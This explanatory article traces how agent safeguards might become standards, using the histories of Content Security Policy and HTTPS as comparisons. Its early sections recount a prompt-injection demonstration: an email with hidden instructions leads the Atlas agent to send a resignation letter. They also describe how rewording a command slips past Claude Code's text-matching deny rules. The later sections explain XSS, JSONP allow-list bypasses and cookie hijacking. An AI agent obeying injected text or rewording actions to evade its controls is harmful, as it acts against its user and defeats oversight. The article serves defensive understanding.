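# How Safeguards for AI Agents Move from Frameworks into Platform Standards

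## What does it mean for an agent safeguard to become a standard?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions for a user, such as clicking, buying, sending messages or running code. A safeguard is any mechanism meant to stop an agent from doing harm or exceeding its authority. Companies and open-source projects built most of today's agent safeguards for their own products, so the protection a person gets depends on which agent they use.

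Older web safeguards started from a similar position. Content Security Policy (a site's list of the scripts its pages may run), HTTPS (encrypted connections) and browser permission prompts all ended up in every major browser, at different speeds and with mixed results. Calling such a safeguard a "standard" can mean that a standards body has approved a document describing it or that every product provides it by default, and either can be true without the other.

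### Agents and the software around them

Onofri (2025), in *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers*, explains agents using the example of entering Barcelona's public holidays in an employer's online calendar. A person can read the dates on the Catalan government's website, then log in at work and type them in. A programmer can write a script that follows the same steps. With an AI agent, the user only types the request, and nobody writes down the steps beforehand. The model opens the pages, finds the dates and prompts the user for permission to use their credentials. Onofri also warns that a model may behave differently when it gets the same input twice, so one successful test is weak evidence about the next run.

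A model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains a model and supplies it to users or developers. An agent framework is the code around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions and keeps its state. When a model "sends an email", it writes a request to send one, and the framework carries out the request. Many safeguards operate between these two steps.

One company can hold several of these roles. Google, for example, trains the Gemini models, makes the Chrome browser and employs people who edit web specifications.

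### Why a logged-in agent is risky

A model receives the user's instructions and the contents of a web page together as text, and it cannot always distinguish the instructions from the other content. Prompt injection exploits this with text in a web page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the agent in Atlas, the company's browser. A separate model, which OpenAI had trained to find weaknesses, generated an email with hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. In the demonstration, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent finds the email in the user's inbox, follows its instructions and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

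The attack worked without any flaw in the browser's code because the agent could both read a stranger's text and use the user's email account. W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), a discussion session for browser engineers, lists three things that are dangerous together: untrusted web content, access to private information and the ability to act for the user. A hijacked agent without access to private information, for instance, has much less to leak.

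Browsers have a strong defence against hostile pages in the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one site from reading or changing pages from another. An agent can get around this policy without breaking it, because it reads the hostile page and then acts on the other site with the user's login, as the user might. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, wrote that a compromised agent with no restrictions effectively bypasses Site Isolation, the Chrome mechanism that keeps websites in separate processes.

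Training helps, and both companies do it, but neither considers it a complete solution. OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection, and Parker calls Chrome's planning model "inherently vulnerable" to it. If a clever page can sometimes fool the model, it matters which safeguards rely on the model's judgement.

### Advisory or enforced, option or default

An advisory safeguard is a label, hint or request that works only if the receiving software acts on it. For example, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which AI applications connect to outside tools and data, lets developers attach annotations to a tool, such as a hint that it only reads data. Most of these hints help an application decide whether to ask the user before it calls the tool (Model Context Protocol, 2026). By default, an application should assume that a tool without annotations may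 make changes. All of this is advisory, so an application can ignore the hints and call the tool anyway.

Software outside the model applies an enforced safeguard regardless of what the model decides. In its documentation for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, Anthropic distinguishes this kind of safeguard from an instruction to the model. A developer can put "never delete files" in the project's instruction file, which will shape what the model tries to do. If the developer adds a deny rule to the settings, Claude Code itself blocks any matching command.

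Some safeguards are enforced more strictly than others, though. Claude Code's command rules match text, so a rule against commands that begin with "git push" misses the same operation when the model writes it as "git -C . push". Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program and points users to sandboxing, which limits file and network access regardless of how the model words a command.

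How firmly software enforces a rule does not determine who can change it. A University of Vermont guide to Claude Code describes two examples. The operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox's file limits regardless of what a command does, but users can widen the sandbox's read access. Permission rules are less robust because they run inside Claude Code, but users cannot undo a deny rule that an administrator has set centrally.

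An optional safeguard protects only the people who find it and switch it on, even if it is enforced. A default applies to everyone who does nothing, though it may still stop nothing if it is only advisory. Atlas, for example, has an optional logged-out mode in which the agent works without the user's accounts. OpenAI recommends it for tasks that need no login, but a user in a hurry may never think of it.

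### Who writes web standards

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership organisation that develops web technologies, calls its finished standards "Recommendations". The WHATWG, which began in 2004, maintains HTML and other "Living Standards" that editors update continually. Its disputes are settled by a Steering Group whose members come from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the companies behind the main browser engines, according to WHATWG's *Further working mode changes*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols that carry data across the internet. It works by "rough consensus and running code", David Clark's early slogan, which ten Oever and Moriarty count among the organisation's founding beliefs.

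At the W3C, new ideas often start in a community group, which anyone can join for free and which needs only five supporters to launch. According to W3C's *FAQ*, these groups only explore proposals and do not create standards. To become a standard, a proposal needs a working group, whose charter the W3C's members review. The working group publishes a Working Draft, then a Candidate Recommendation and finally a Recommendation. Under *Process 2025* (Daoust, 2025), the working group decides when to advance, and W3C staff must agree. The final step also requires a review by representatives of the member organisations. In August 2025, W3C dropped another stage, the Proposed Recommendation, to reduce administration (W3C, 2025).

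WebMCP is an example of the first of these moves. It is a proposed browser interface through which a web page offers tools to agents, and despite its name, it is not MCP. It began in a community group, and by June its developers were preparing to transfer it to a working group, according to minutes from W3C (2026).

A W3C Recommendation does not oblige browser makers to implement it. In web standards, software that deals with websites on its user's behalf is called a "user agent". W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft that the W3C has not endorsed, says that user agents include browsers and generative AI systems that act for users. It also acknowledges that user agents choose which specifications to implement. The WHATWG takes this into account in its *Workstream Policy*, which says that Living Standards should contain only features that the major browser engines are likely to implement.

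### Six stages

A safeguard that goes all the way from one product to the whole web, or to all agents, passes through six stages:

1. One team builds it.
2. Other teams copy it.
3. A group writes it into a shared specification.
4. Platforms, such as browsers and operating systems, ship it.
5. Platforms switch it on by default.
6. Platforms block or mark the unsafe alternative.

Copying spreads an idea quickly, but each team implements it differently. The shared specification lets a website or a tester rely on the same behaviour from different products. The last stage puts pressure on anyone who has not yet changed. Browsers used to show a broken lock icon for sites without encryption, and some now show "not secure" in the address bar, where every visitor can see it.

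Safeguards can stop at any of these steps, and they do not always go through them in order. W3C lets software makers implement community group reports at their own risk, so a browser can ship a feature years before a Recommendation exists.

### One rule, four possible owners

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare prices for a T-shirt, and someone has planted an instruction in a product review telling agents to order the most expensive one. A sensible rule would require the agent to ask the user before it buys anything. That rule could be put in four places.

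| Where the rule sits | Who can see the purchase | Who can stop it | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | The model, from the page and the task | The model, if it decides to ask | The model provider, by retraining |
| Framework code | The framework, as a request to use a tool | The framework, by refusing to run the request | Developers, users and administrators, in settings |
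| Browser | The browser, as a page and a click | The browser, by holding back the click | The browser maker, in an update |
| Standard | Only the products that implement it | Only the products that implement it | The group that maintains the text |

Training has an advantage because the model can use the page and its task to recognise a purchase, even in a shop no programmer has heard of. The provider can also improve the model centrally, as OpenAI did when it sent a retrained model to all Atlas users after finding the class of attacks that included the resignation letter. But a review that leads the model to buy something may also lead it to skip asking the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* states that the company "often" designs agents to ask before steps such as completing a purchase, which is well short of a guarantee.

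A fixed rule in framework code does not take the review as input, so the review's text cannot override it. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule on a shop's ordering tool would pause every order made through it, even where a more specific rule allowed the order. But if the agent orders through the shop's web page with a general clicking tool, the framework may register only a click, and a rule broad enough to catch the order button would interrupt every other click too. People who get that many prompts tend to approve without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users can also start Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts, unless an administrator has disabled it.

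Chrome's safeguards depend heavily on what the browser can recognise. Before the agent goes to a banking or medical site, Chrome checks a list of sensitive sites and asks the user for permission. It also asks before the agent signs in through Google's password manager, and the model has no direct access to the stored passwords. Parker promises less for purchases and says the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or hand the last step to the user. Judging whether a particular button spends money is harder than matching a site against a list, and Google is still working on the edge cases. Chrome's automatic updates can deliver each improvement quickly, but they don't help with an agent that orders through a shop's programming interface and never opens a page in Chrome.

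A standard could apply to all of these products, but it would require only what its wording requires. The July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call. In technical specifications, a capitalised SHOULD marks a strong recommendation that implementers may set aside for good reason, while MUST marks a requirement. The specification also lets each application choose the form of the interaction. One product could ask the user before every order and another could show a running list of actions with a stop button, and both could plausibly claim to follow the text.

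The purchase rule has therefore moved unevenly through the six stages. OpenAI and Google have each built a version and made it the default in their own agents, but the shared MCP specification contains only a general recommendation about tool calls. A user who switches from one of these agents to another company's product cannot count on being asked the same question before the agent spends money.

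## How did Content Security Policy become a standard, and why did many sites use it badly?

Content Security Policy (CSP) has gone through most of the six stages. Mozilla built a version, Chrome's developers took up the idea, W3C published a shared specification, and every major browser now enforces it. But a browser can only enforce the policy a website sends, and most sites that try to restrict scripts send one that would do little to stop an attacker.

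### Cross-site scripting

Suppose the T-shirt shop puts customers' reviews into its pages without checking them. Someone submits a review that contains a program in JavaScript, the language that browsers run. The shop's server stores the review, and every later visitor's browser runs the program as part of the shop's page. The same-origin policy doesn't block the program, because it comes from the shop's own site. The program can read whatever the visitor sees, change the page or place an order in the visitor's name. Security engineers call this attack cross-site scripting, or XSS.

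The shop can prevent this by escaping the reviews, which means converting special characters so that the browser shows the code as text instead of running it. A large site has to do this everywhere it displays outside text, and one omission may be enough for an attacker. Stamm, Sterne and Markham (2010) argued in *Reining in the Web with Content Security Policy* that such measures are never perfect and that sites need another layer of defence. They traced XSS to the browser's inability to distinguish content the server meant to send from content an attacker added, much as a model can mistake text in a web page for an instruction. Under their design, the site declares which scripts it uses and the browser blocks the rest.

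### Reading a policy

A site usually sends its policy in a header, a piece of information that travels with the page but that visitors don't see. The shop might send this one:

```
Content-Security-Policy:
  default-src 'self';
  script-src 'self' maps.example;
  img-src *;
  object-src 'none';
  report-uri /csp-reports
```

The `default-src 'self'` line covers every type of content that has no line of its own, such as fonts, and allows it only from the shop's own site. The `script-src` line allows script files from the shop and from maps.example, which supplies a map of the shop's branches. Images may come from anywhere. The `object-src 'none'` line blocks plug-ins such as the old Flash player, which could also run scripts. Whenever the browser blocks something, it sends a report to the address in the last line.

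Restricting scripts also makes the browser refuse inline scripts, meaning code in the page itself and not in a separate file. This includes event handlers, such as code that runs when someone clicks a button. The script in the malicious review is inline, so it no longer runs, but neither does the shop's own inline code. The shop can move its code into separate files, which may take months on an old site, or it can add the keyword `'unsafe-inline'` to the `script-src` line, which fixes the page immediately but lets the review's script run again.

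The `script-src` line above is an allow list: it lists approved sources, and it approves everything they serve, which is its weakness. Some hosts offer JSONP, an old technique for delivering data as a script, in which the request's web address includes the name of a function to run. If maps.example offers JSONP, the attacker can write a review that loads a script from maps.example with a command of their choice in the address. The browser runs the script because maps.example is on the list.

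A nonce gets around this problem. It is a random value that the server generates afresh for each page and puts both in the policy and on each of its own script tags:

```
Content-Security-Policy:
  script-src 'nonce-k7Qx2vTz' 'strict-dynamic';
  object-src 'none'
```

Here the browser runs only scripts that carry the nonce k7Qx2vTz. The attacker wrote the review before the server generated that value and cannot guess it. Maps and advertisements often use scripts that load other scripts. The keyword `'strict-dynamic'` lets a script with a valid nonce do this, and it makes the browser ignore any list of approved hosts. For inline code that never changes, a site can instead use a hash, a fingerprint of the script's exact text. But a nonce does not work on an event handler, so the shop would still have to rewrite its buttons.

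A site can also test a policy before enforcing it. If it sends the same policy under the name `Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only`, the browser reports what it would have blocked but doesn't block it. Developers can fix the problems that appear in the reports and then switch to the enforced version.

### From Mozilla's prototype to W3C

Gervase Markham of Mozilla and the security researcher Robert Hansen were discussing "content restrictions" by 2007, according to Mozilla's *Content Security Policy 1.0 Lands In Firefox*. Brandon Sterne and Sid Stamm then built a prototype for Firefox. In their 2010 paper with Markham, they reported trying it on Mozilla's Add-Ons site and called the scheme easy to deploy.

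Firefox 4 shipped CSP in March 2011, under the header name `X-Content-Security-Policy`. Chrome followed in August with `X-WebKit-CSP`. W3C published its first working draft that November, with a syntax quite different from Firefox's. For example, Firefox's `allow` became `default-src`. For a while, sites had to send two headers to be protected in both browsers. The specification became a Candidate Recommendation a year later, and in 2013 Chrome 25 and Firefox 23 adopted the shared header, `Content-Security-Policy`. Internet Explorer 10 supported only one CSP directive.

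W3C's version also reversed a default. Mozilla's *Security/CSP/Specification*, now deprecated, required browsers to block all content if the author left out the `allow` line. In CSP 1.0, if the `default-src` line is missing, any type of content without its own rule may load from anywhere. Mozilla explained that the stricter behaviour had made the old syntax hard to extend. The new default solved that problem but made it easier for authors to leave a gap without noticing.

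Level 2 of the standard added nonces and hashes, and W3C made it a Recommendation in December 2016. Level 3 added `'strict-dynamic'`, which *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) proposed. Chrome had already implemented it when the paper came out, but Level 3 was still a W3C Working Draft in November 2024 (Frontend Dogma, *"csp" News Archive*).

### Hickson's objection

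Ian Hickson, then the editor of the HTML standard, thought that CSP was "orders of magnitude too complicated" to succeed on the web. He raised this objection in *Comments on the Content Security Policy specification* (2009), almost two years before Firefox 4. He took a short policy from Mozilla's draft and guessed that a typical developer would have about a 50:50 chance of working out whether a click handler would still run under it. He predicted that developers would keep changing their policies until their sites worked, then assume they were safe, and might even become less careful about XSS.

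Dan Veditz of Mozilla replied that a forgotten permission would usually break the page, so authors would soon notice it. He added that Mozilla was not building CSP for untrained people. Hickson answered that untrained people would use it anyway, by copying policies from tutorials. Sterne expected most of them to copy the simplest policy, `allow self`, which permits only the site's own files. Hickson doubted this because `allow self` would break inline scripts, analytics and advertisements.

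Bil Corry, another participant, agreed that CSP would only ever have partial coverage but suggested counting users instead of sites. If one site as large as Twitter adopted it, millions of people would gain some protection. Hickson replied, "Assuming they got it right."

Later that month Hickson proposed simplifying CSP by merging the separate rules for images, media, plug-ins and frames, making `'self'` the default for everything, and moving the switch for inline scripts out of `script-src`. The 2010 design had a separate place for that switch, but W3C put it back into `script-src`, and the separate rules for each type of content remained.

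### How well the policies worked

Weichselbaum and three colleagues at Google tested Hickson's prediction, though that was not their stated aim. They searched a Google index of about 106 billion pages and found CSP on roughly 1.7 million hostnames, well under 1% of the total. A million of these hostnames belonged to five e-commerce applications that reused a few policies, so the team removed duplicates, leaving 26,011 distinct policies. They then used automated checks to look for known ways to bypass each one.

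Of the 22,425 policies that were in force and restricted scripts, 94.68% had a hole that an attacker could easily use. Most of these holes came from `'unsafe-inline'` without a nonce, which appeared in 87.63% of the policies and allows the kind of script that CSP is meant to stop. An attacker would still have had to find an XSS flaw in the site, but the policy would not have stopped them from exploiting it.

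More carefully written policies did only slightly better. The team could still bypass 51.05% of the 2,437 policies that had no obviously unsafe keywords or wildcards, mainly because of their allow lists. The median policy allowed 12 hosts, and the team could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length. Of the 15 hosts that appeared most often in `script-src` lines, 14 served something an attacker could use, although two of them were useful only when combined with another unsafe setting. Nine of the 15 belonged to Google itself. A site that lists one of these hosts cannot fix the host and may not know that it offers JSONP.

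Veditz's point about omissions was also much weaker by then. Under W3C's default, an author who restricts scripts but forgets about plug-ins leaves them unrestricted, and nothing on the page breaks to reveal the mistake. Weichselbaum and colleagues found this gap in 9.4% of the script policies.

Google's engineers ran into similar trouble with their own products. In February 2015 they began enforcing an allow list on Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users. They had to make five major changes to the list that year, and it grew to 15 long paths, at least one of which still led to a JSONP service. When they switched to nonces with `'strict-dynamic'`, they didn't have to rewrite any code, because their scripts already carried nonces. By the time they published the paper, they had not needed to change the policy again. An application without nonces, or one full of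 event handlers, would have needed far more work.

### Years of trial runs

A single snapshot cannot show whether sites with weak policies were improving them. In *Complex Security Policy?* (2020), Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to follow 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018. By the end, 1,032 of the sites enforced a CSP, but only 421 used it to restrict scripts. The others used it for simpler jobs, such as upgrading connections to HTTPS or stopping other sites from displaying their pages in a frame.

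Almost 90% of the 421 sites still allowed inline scripts without a nonce or hash, years after Level 2 introduced both. Event handlers were probably part of the reason. The researchers, who checked only start pages, found them on 180 of the 378 sites that used `'unsafe-inline'`.

Report-only mode was supposed to make the change manageable. The archive contained 449 sites that had tried out a script policy this way, but only 130 of them later enforced one, and more than half never enforced a CSP of any kind. Most of the sites that looked closely at the work decided against it, though report-only mode did let them learn that the policy would break their pages before it broke anything for visitors.

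Airbnb kept going and needed more than three years:

- In November 2014 it began a report-only trial with 17 approved script sources.
- By March 2015 the list had grown to 21, and Airbnb then approved every site that used HTTPS, which includes any site that an attacker cares to set up.
- It enforced this weak policy in May 2015, turned it off eight days later and restored it after another two weeks.
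- Over the next two and a half years it changed the policy 222 times, still allowing scripts from any HTTPS site.
- In January 2018 it enforced a limited list, which lasted three days.
- In March 2018 it enforced a limited list again and kept it until the study ended.

This is close to what Hickson had described, except that Airbnb's engineers evidently did not assume they were safe once the site worked.

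An allow list can also become unsafe without being changed. Roth and colleagues found that 50 of the 373 sites that listed script domains had at some point approved one that an attacker might have been able to exploit. Some of the domains had expired, so anyone could have registered them. Others were typing errors, such as "optmster.com", which the credit bureau Experian approved for seven months.

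### Twelve developers

In *12 Angry Developers*, Roth, Gröber and colleagues (2021) studied what goes wrong when developers write policies. They interviewed 12 web developers with CSP experience and had them draw an XSS attack and write a policy for a small application, deliberately filled with inline scripts, event handlers and code from other sites. Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common a mistake is, but the researchers could watch the mistakes as they happened.

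Sterne was partly right about how developers would work, since nine of the 12 said they start with a strict policy and loosen it as things break. Their next steps were closer to Hickson's prediction. Ten approved an outside supplier's whole domain, and none used a nonce for the supplier's script, although the researchers considered that the easiest and safest option. Several were following online guides that recommended approving domains and presented nonces only as a fix for inline code. One participant believed that CSP also prevents cross-site request forgery, a different attack. Hickson worried about this kind of false confidence, but one case is little evidence of how often it leads developers to drop other defences.

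Much of the trouble came from practical obstacles rather than misunderstanding. Ten participants cited a lack of time or money. Eight complained that browsers supported CSP differently (Safari did not yet have `'strict-dynamic'`), and six said their web framework could get in the way. In report-only mode, browser extensions caused false alarms by inserting code into pages. One participant described a team whose faulty policy generated hundreds of errors per page and overwhelmed the server that collected the reports.

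Hickson's diagnosis therefore explains only part of the problem. A policy language with half as many directives would have been easier to read, but developers of sites with a lot of inline code would still have had to rewrite that code or allow it.

CSP's difficult part also made its easy parts seem difficult. Stock and Steffens (2021), in *Content Security Policy*, quote a site operator who had struggled with an older header for controlling frames and did not want to deal with CSP, calling it "a complex beast". Yet controlling frames with CSP takes a single line.

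### Adoption since then

CSP use grew from 1,365 of the top million sites in August 2015 to 170,057 in June 2026, according to Helme's *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (2026). Report-only headers, which test a policy without enforcing it, rose from 211 to 9,979, so most sites with a policy still don't appear to be running a trial alongside it. HTTP Archive's *Security* chapter of the 2025 Web Almanac found CSP on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% a year earlier.

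Many of these policies have nothing to do with scripts. Five stock headers that only upgrade connections or control framing make up about 54% of the CSP headers that HTTP Archive collected from mobile pages. They are useful, and a site can send them without knowing anything about its own code, but they don't stop XSS.

Among sites with a `script-src` rule, 92% include `'unsafe-inline'`. This somewhat overstates the problem, because modern browsers ignore that keyword when the policy also contains a nonce, and developers often keep it for old browsers. About 20% of these sites use nonces, so at least 72% have `'unsafe-inline'` without a nonce. A few of those may use hashes, which also make modern browsers ignore the keyword. The corresponding figure in 2016 was 87.63%, but Weichselbaum and colleagues counted each distinct policy once while HTTP Archive counts sites, so the difference is only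 a rough sign of progress.

Report URI's *Ten Years of Web Security* (2026) gives a much lower figure, with `'unsafe-inline'` in 46.8% of the 170,057 policies from the June crawl. That total includes policies without any script rule, which have no reason to contain the keyword.

### What helped

Corry's argument about large sites has held up fairly well. At Google, which has the engineers to add nonces across its products, XSS fell from 30% of payments to outside bug-finders in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023, according to Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting*. Report URI sells a service for collecting CSP reports, so it has an interest in success stories. Google was also making its page templates safer during those years, which may explain part of the drop. Dropbox deployed a policy in 2015 and still sends one.

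Smaller sites have gained more from safer defaults in web frameworks, the ready-made code that developers build sites on. React, Angular and Django escape text by default, so a T-shirt shop built with one of them would normally display the malicious review as harmless text, with or without a CSP. Django 6.0, released in December 2025, also has built-in CSP support and can generate the nonces. This removes one obstacle the 12 developers described, although the shop still has to turn CSP on and choose the rules.

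Turning CSP on by default does not necessarily work either. Roth and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gorski and others asked 30 students to add a Google map to a web page using the Play framework. Enforcing CSP by default did not make the results more secure. The students were not professionals, but the task was realistic, since a strict default is most likely to get in the way when a site needs external content.

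The payment card industry also applied pressure. Since 31 March 2025 its security standard, PCI DSS, has required many online merchants to keep an inventory of the scripts on their payment pages, authorise each one and check its integrity. CSP is one of the methods the standard suggests. The inventory may matter more than the header, because someone has to find out what each script is for, and a good policy depends on knowing this. Outside requirements can also lead sites to add a header only to pass a check. Four of the 12 developers had first turned to CSP because of consultants or security tests, and some online scanners check only that a site has a policy, without looking for `'unsafe-inline'`.

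Report URI describes a similar split across ten years of crawls. Protections a hosting company or other infrastructure provider can switch on for its customers improved steadily, while those each site has to finish configuring did not. CSP contains both kinds. A hosting company can add the line that upgrades connections to HTTPS for thousands of shops at once, but it can't write their `script-src` rules without knowing which scripts each shop needs. Similarly, a provider can't list the websites or tools an agent may use without knowing what that agent needs, and a developer in a hurry can make the errors disappear by allowing everything.

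## How did HTTPS become the default?

HTTPS took more than 30 years to become the default, even though hosting companies can switch it on for their customers. Netscape introduced it in the mid-1990s, mainly to protect payments and passwords. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that between 55% and 70% of page loads still did not use HTTPS in 2015. In 2026, Chrome started asking all its users for permission before opening a public site over an unencrypted connection.

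### What HTTPS protects against

When a customer opens the T-shirt shop's site over plain HTTP on a café's Wi-Fi, the pages and everything the customer types travel as readable text. Other people on the network can copy it. Anyone who controls equipment along the route, such as an internet provider, can also change it, for example by inserting advertisements or malicious code into the pages.

HTTPS sends the same messages through an encrypted connection. The shop's server first presents a certificate, a file in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to the shop's domain name. The browser checks the authority's signature, then agrees with the server on keys for the session. This stops outsiders from reading or altering the traffic and lets the browser confirm that it has reached the right server (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, *Measuring HTTPS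 Adoption on the Web*, 2017). Someone on the network may still see which site the customer is visiting and how much data passes.

HTTPS does not prevent cross-site scripting, because a malicious script in a review stored on the shop's own server would arrive encrypted and still run. But CSP needs HTTPS. Without it, an attacker could delete the policy before it reached the browser.

### Costs for sites, harm for users

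In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain, and $766 for one that also covered its subdomains. A small shop owner had to generate a key, prove control of the domain, sometimes wait for days, and then configure the server. Installing the certificate often took administrators over an hour, and they had to repeat it every year or so.

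Site owners often made mistakes with HTTPS certificates. Aas and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were configured correctly, and about 13% were configured so badly that some visitors could not reach the site. Site owners also let about 20% of trusted certificates expire before renewing them. Browsers showed a warning for an expired certificate but not for a site that had never used HTTPS, so a site owner who tried to protect customers could look less safe than one who did nothing.

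Large sites could afford the certificates but had more to migrate. Browsers refuse to run scripts from unencrypted sources on an HTTPS page, so a publisher's advertising and analytics suppliers had to switch too. *Twitter now HTTPS by default* (iTnews) reported that some sites also hesitated because encryption might slow their pages and annoy customers. CNET worried about speed, search ranking and advertising income before it migrated, but all three improved afterwards, according to notes from a Google developer event (Justia, 2017). Companies that tell their story at a Google event are probably not typical.

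Sites bore all these costs, while the harm from unencrypted connections fell mainly on their users. If someone hijacked a customer's account over a café's Wi-Fi, the customer would often have had no way to know that the site's unencrypted connection was to blame.

### Firesheep

Many sites encrypted only the login page. After a user logged in, the site sent the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser returned with every later request to identify the user. Those requests were unencrypted, so anyone who copied the cookie could use the account without the password.

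Security engineers had known this for years. In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler (codebutler, 2010) released Firesheep, a Firefox extension that made the attack easy for anyone. It listed people on the same open Wi-Fi network whose cookies it had captured, and double-clicking a name opened that person's account. Butler told Good Morning America that websites had ignored their responsibility to users for too long, and he hoped the tool would help users demand better.

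Facebook announced an HTTPS option three months later. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook Finally Adds HTTPS, but Still Broken* (2011) complained that the setting did not work yet and that Facebook should have turned it on for everyone, since most people would never hear of it. In March, Twitter (2011) added an HTTPS checkbox at the bottom of its settings page and cited unsecured Wi-Fi as a reason to use it. Twitter made HTTPS the default in February 2012, when Facebook still had not.

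The timing suggests that Firesheep led these companies to adopt HTTPS sooner, although Gmail had already made it the default in January 2010, nine months before the tool existed. Firesheep did not make certificates cheaper for small shops.

### Surveillance and the IETF

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, that described the mass collection of internet traffic. The IETF responded in May 2014 with RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, which records its consensus that such monitoring is a technical attack and that designers of IETF protocols should counter it where possible.

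RFC 7258 guided the designers of new protocols but did not require any website to use HTTPS. Public concern may have mattered more for adoption. Felt and colleagues write that many large sites switched to HTTPS after surveillance and tampering came to public attention. One of their examples is the American phone company Verizon inserting tracking codes into its customers' web traffic. They did not try to measure how much of the later growth in HTTPS use came from this public attention.

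### Free certificates

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, made certificates free and removed most of the work of getting one. Researchers at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had been designing a way to issue certificates automatically since 2012, while a team at Mozilla was planning a free certificate authority. The two groups joined forces in May 2013, shortly before the first Snowden stories, so the disclosures cannot have been the original motive. The service opened to the public in December 2015.

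A shop gets a certificate from Let's Encrypt in four steps:

1. A program on the shop's server requests a certificate for the shop's domain name.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge, usually to publish a particular value at a particular address on the site.
3. Let's Encrypt looks up the address. If the value is there, the program evidently controls the site, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate.
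4. The program installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires.

Nobody at the shop or at Let's Encrypt has to do anything by hand. This allowed the organisation to issue certificates for 223 million domain names by January 2019 with a small staff (13 people that May). Its certificates last only 90 days, partly to push people towards automation, since few would want to renew by hand every quarter. The IETF later standardised the protocol, called ACME, so other authorities can offer the same automatic service.

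Hosting companies drove much of the remaining adoption. About 200 of them built Let's Encrypt into their services, and website builders such as Squarespace and Wix provided HTTPS to all their customers. A shop owner using one of these services might have gained HTTPS without hearing of certificates. Older certificate authorities did not respond by cutting prices, and in 2019 the five largest charged at least as much as in 2015.

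Aas and colleagues, who include the founders of Let's Encrypt, conclude that the certificate authority was responsible for significant growth in HTTPS. Their figures support this much better for small sites than for large ones. Let's Encrypt supplied certificates to 35% of the HTTPS sites in the top million, but only 5% of those in the top thousand. Its certificates protected just 3.6% of new encrypted connections made by users of Firefox's test version. Most of the growth in encrypted browsing therefore probably came from large sites with certificates from other authorities.

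### A mandate, a ranking signal and new features

In June 2015 the White House Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies to move their public websites to HTTPS by the end of 2016. 18F (2017), a technology team inside the government, reported that HTTPS went from a clear minority to a clear majority of the executive branch's .gov domains after the order, and that the government had overtaken the private sector. 18F was reviewing its own employer's policy. Still, the comparison with private sites is more informative than a before-and-after count, because both groups could use the free certificates that became available during the period but only the agencies were required to switch.

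In August 2014 Google introduced a gentler incentive by using HTTPS as "a very lightweight signal" in favour of a site when ranking search results. Felt and colleagues write that this should "in theory" encourage sites that care about their ranking to adopt HTTPS, but they do not estimate its effect.

Browser makers also began to reserve new features for secure contexts, meaning pages delivered over a protected connection. These features included service workers, which are scripts that can keep a site working offline. In April 2016, Chrome extended the approach to an existing feature and stopped sharing the user's location with unencrypted pages. These restrictions improve security, because an attacker who can alter a page could otherwise use the features available to it. They also gave developers an argument for HTTPS that their managers might accept, because a site could not use the new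 features without it.

Felt and colleagues attribute part of the growth among top sites to this incentive, but they also point out a drawback. In early 2017, only 10% of the roughly one million sites they tested sent visitors to HTTPS by default. Developers of the other 90% would have had more work to do before they could rely on a restricted feature, and if too many had given up, the feature might have failed. Browsers still restrict features this way. Chrome's recent permission for reaching devices on a user's local network, for instance, is available only in secure contexts.

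### Measuring adoption before warning people

By 2017 browser makers were considering warnings on all unencrypted pages, and they needed to know how often people would see them. Felt and colleagues, who worked at Google, Mozilla and Cisco, found that the answer depended heavily on what they counted. In their example, two people search for cats and open the same nine unencrypted results. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so the browser counts one encrypted page load (the search) and nine unencrypted ones, and her share of HTTPS is 10%. Bob goes back to the search page between results, which counts as another encrypted page load each time, so his share is 50%.

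The team therefore compared several measures. In Chrome on Windows in February 2017, the shares of browsing over HTTPS were:

| Country | Full page loads | Page loads, including moves within a page | Time spent on pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 77% | 76% |
| Germany | 56% | 71% | 68% |
| Japan | 36% | 55% | 52% |
| South Korea | 29% | 44% | 44% |

The second column is higher because sites such as Facebook, which used HTTPS, often change what is on the screen without loading a new page. The planned warnings would have appeared on about a third of page loads in the United States but on most in South Korea, and the researchers noted that people may stop noticing a warning they see all the time.

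Adoption looked much weaker when measured by the share of sites using HTTPS. Among 100 top sites outside Google, the share that used HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in a year. Across the list of about a million sites, it rose from 5% to only 10% in ten months. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) observed the following year that most of the pages people visited used HTTPS because a minority of popular sites did.

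### "Not secure"

Chrome introduced its label in steps. From January 2017 it marked unencrypted pages that collected passwords or credit card numbers as "Not secure", and Firefox added a similar warning. In October, Chrome extended the label to unencrypted pages where a user typed anything, and to every unencrypted page in its private browsing mode. In July 2018 it began labelling all unencrypted pages.

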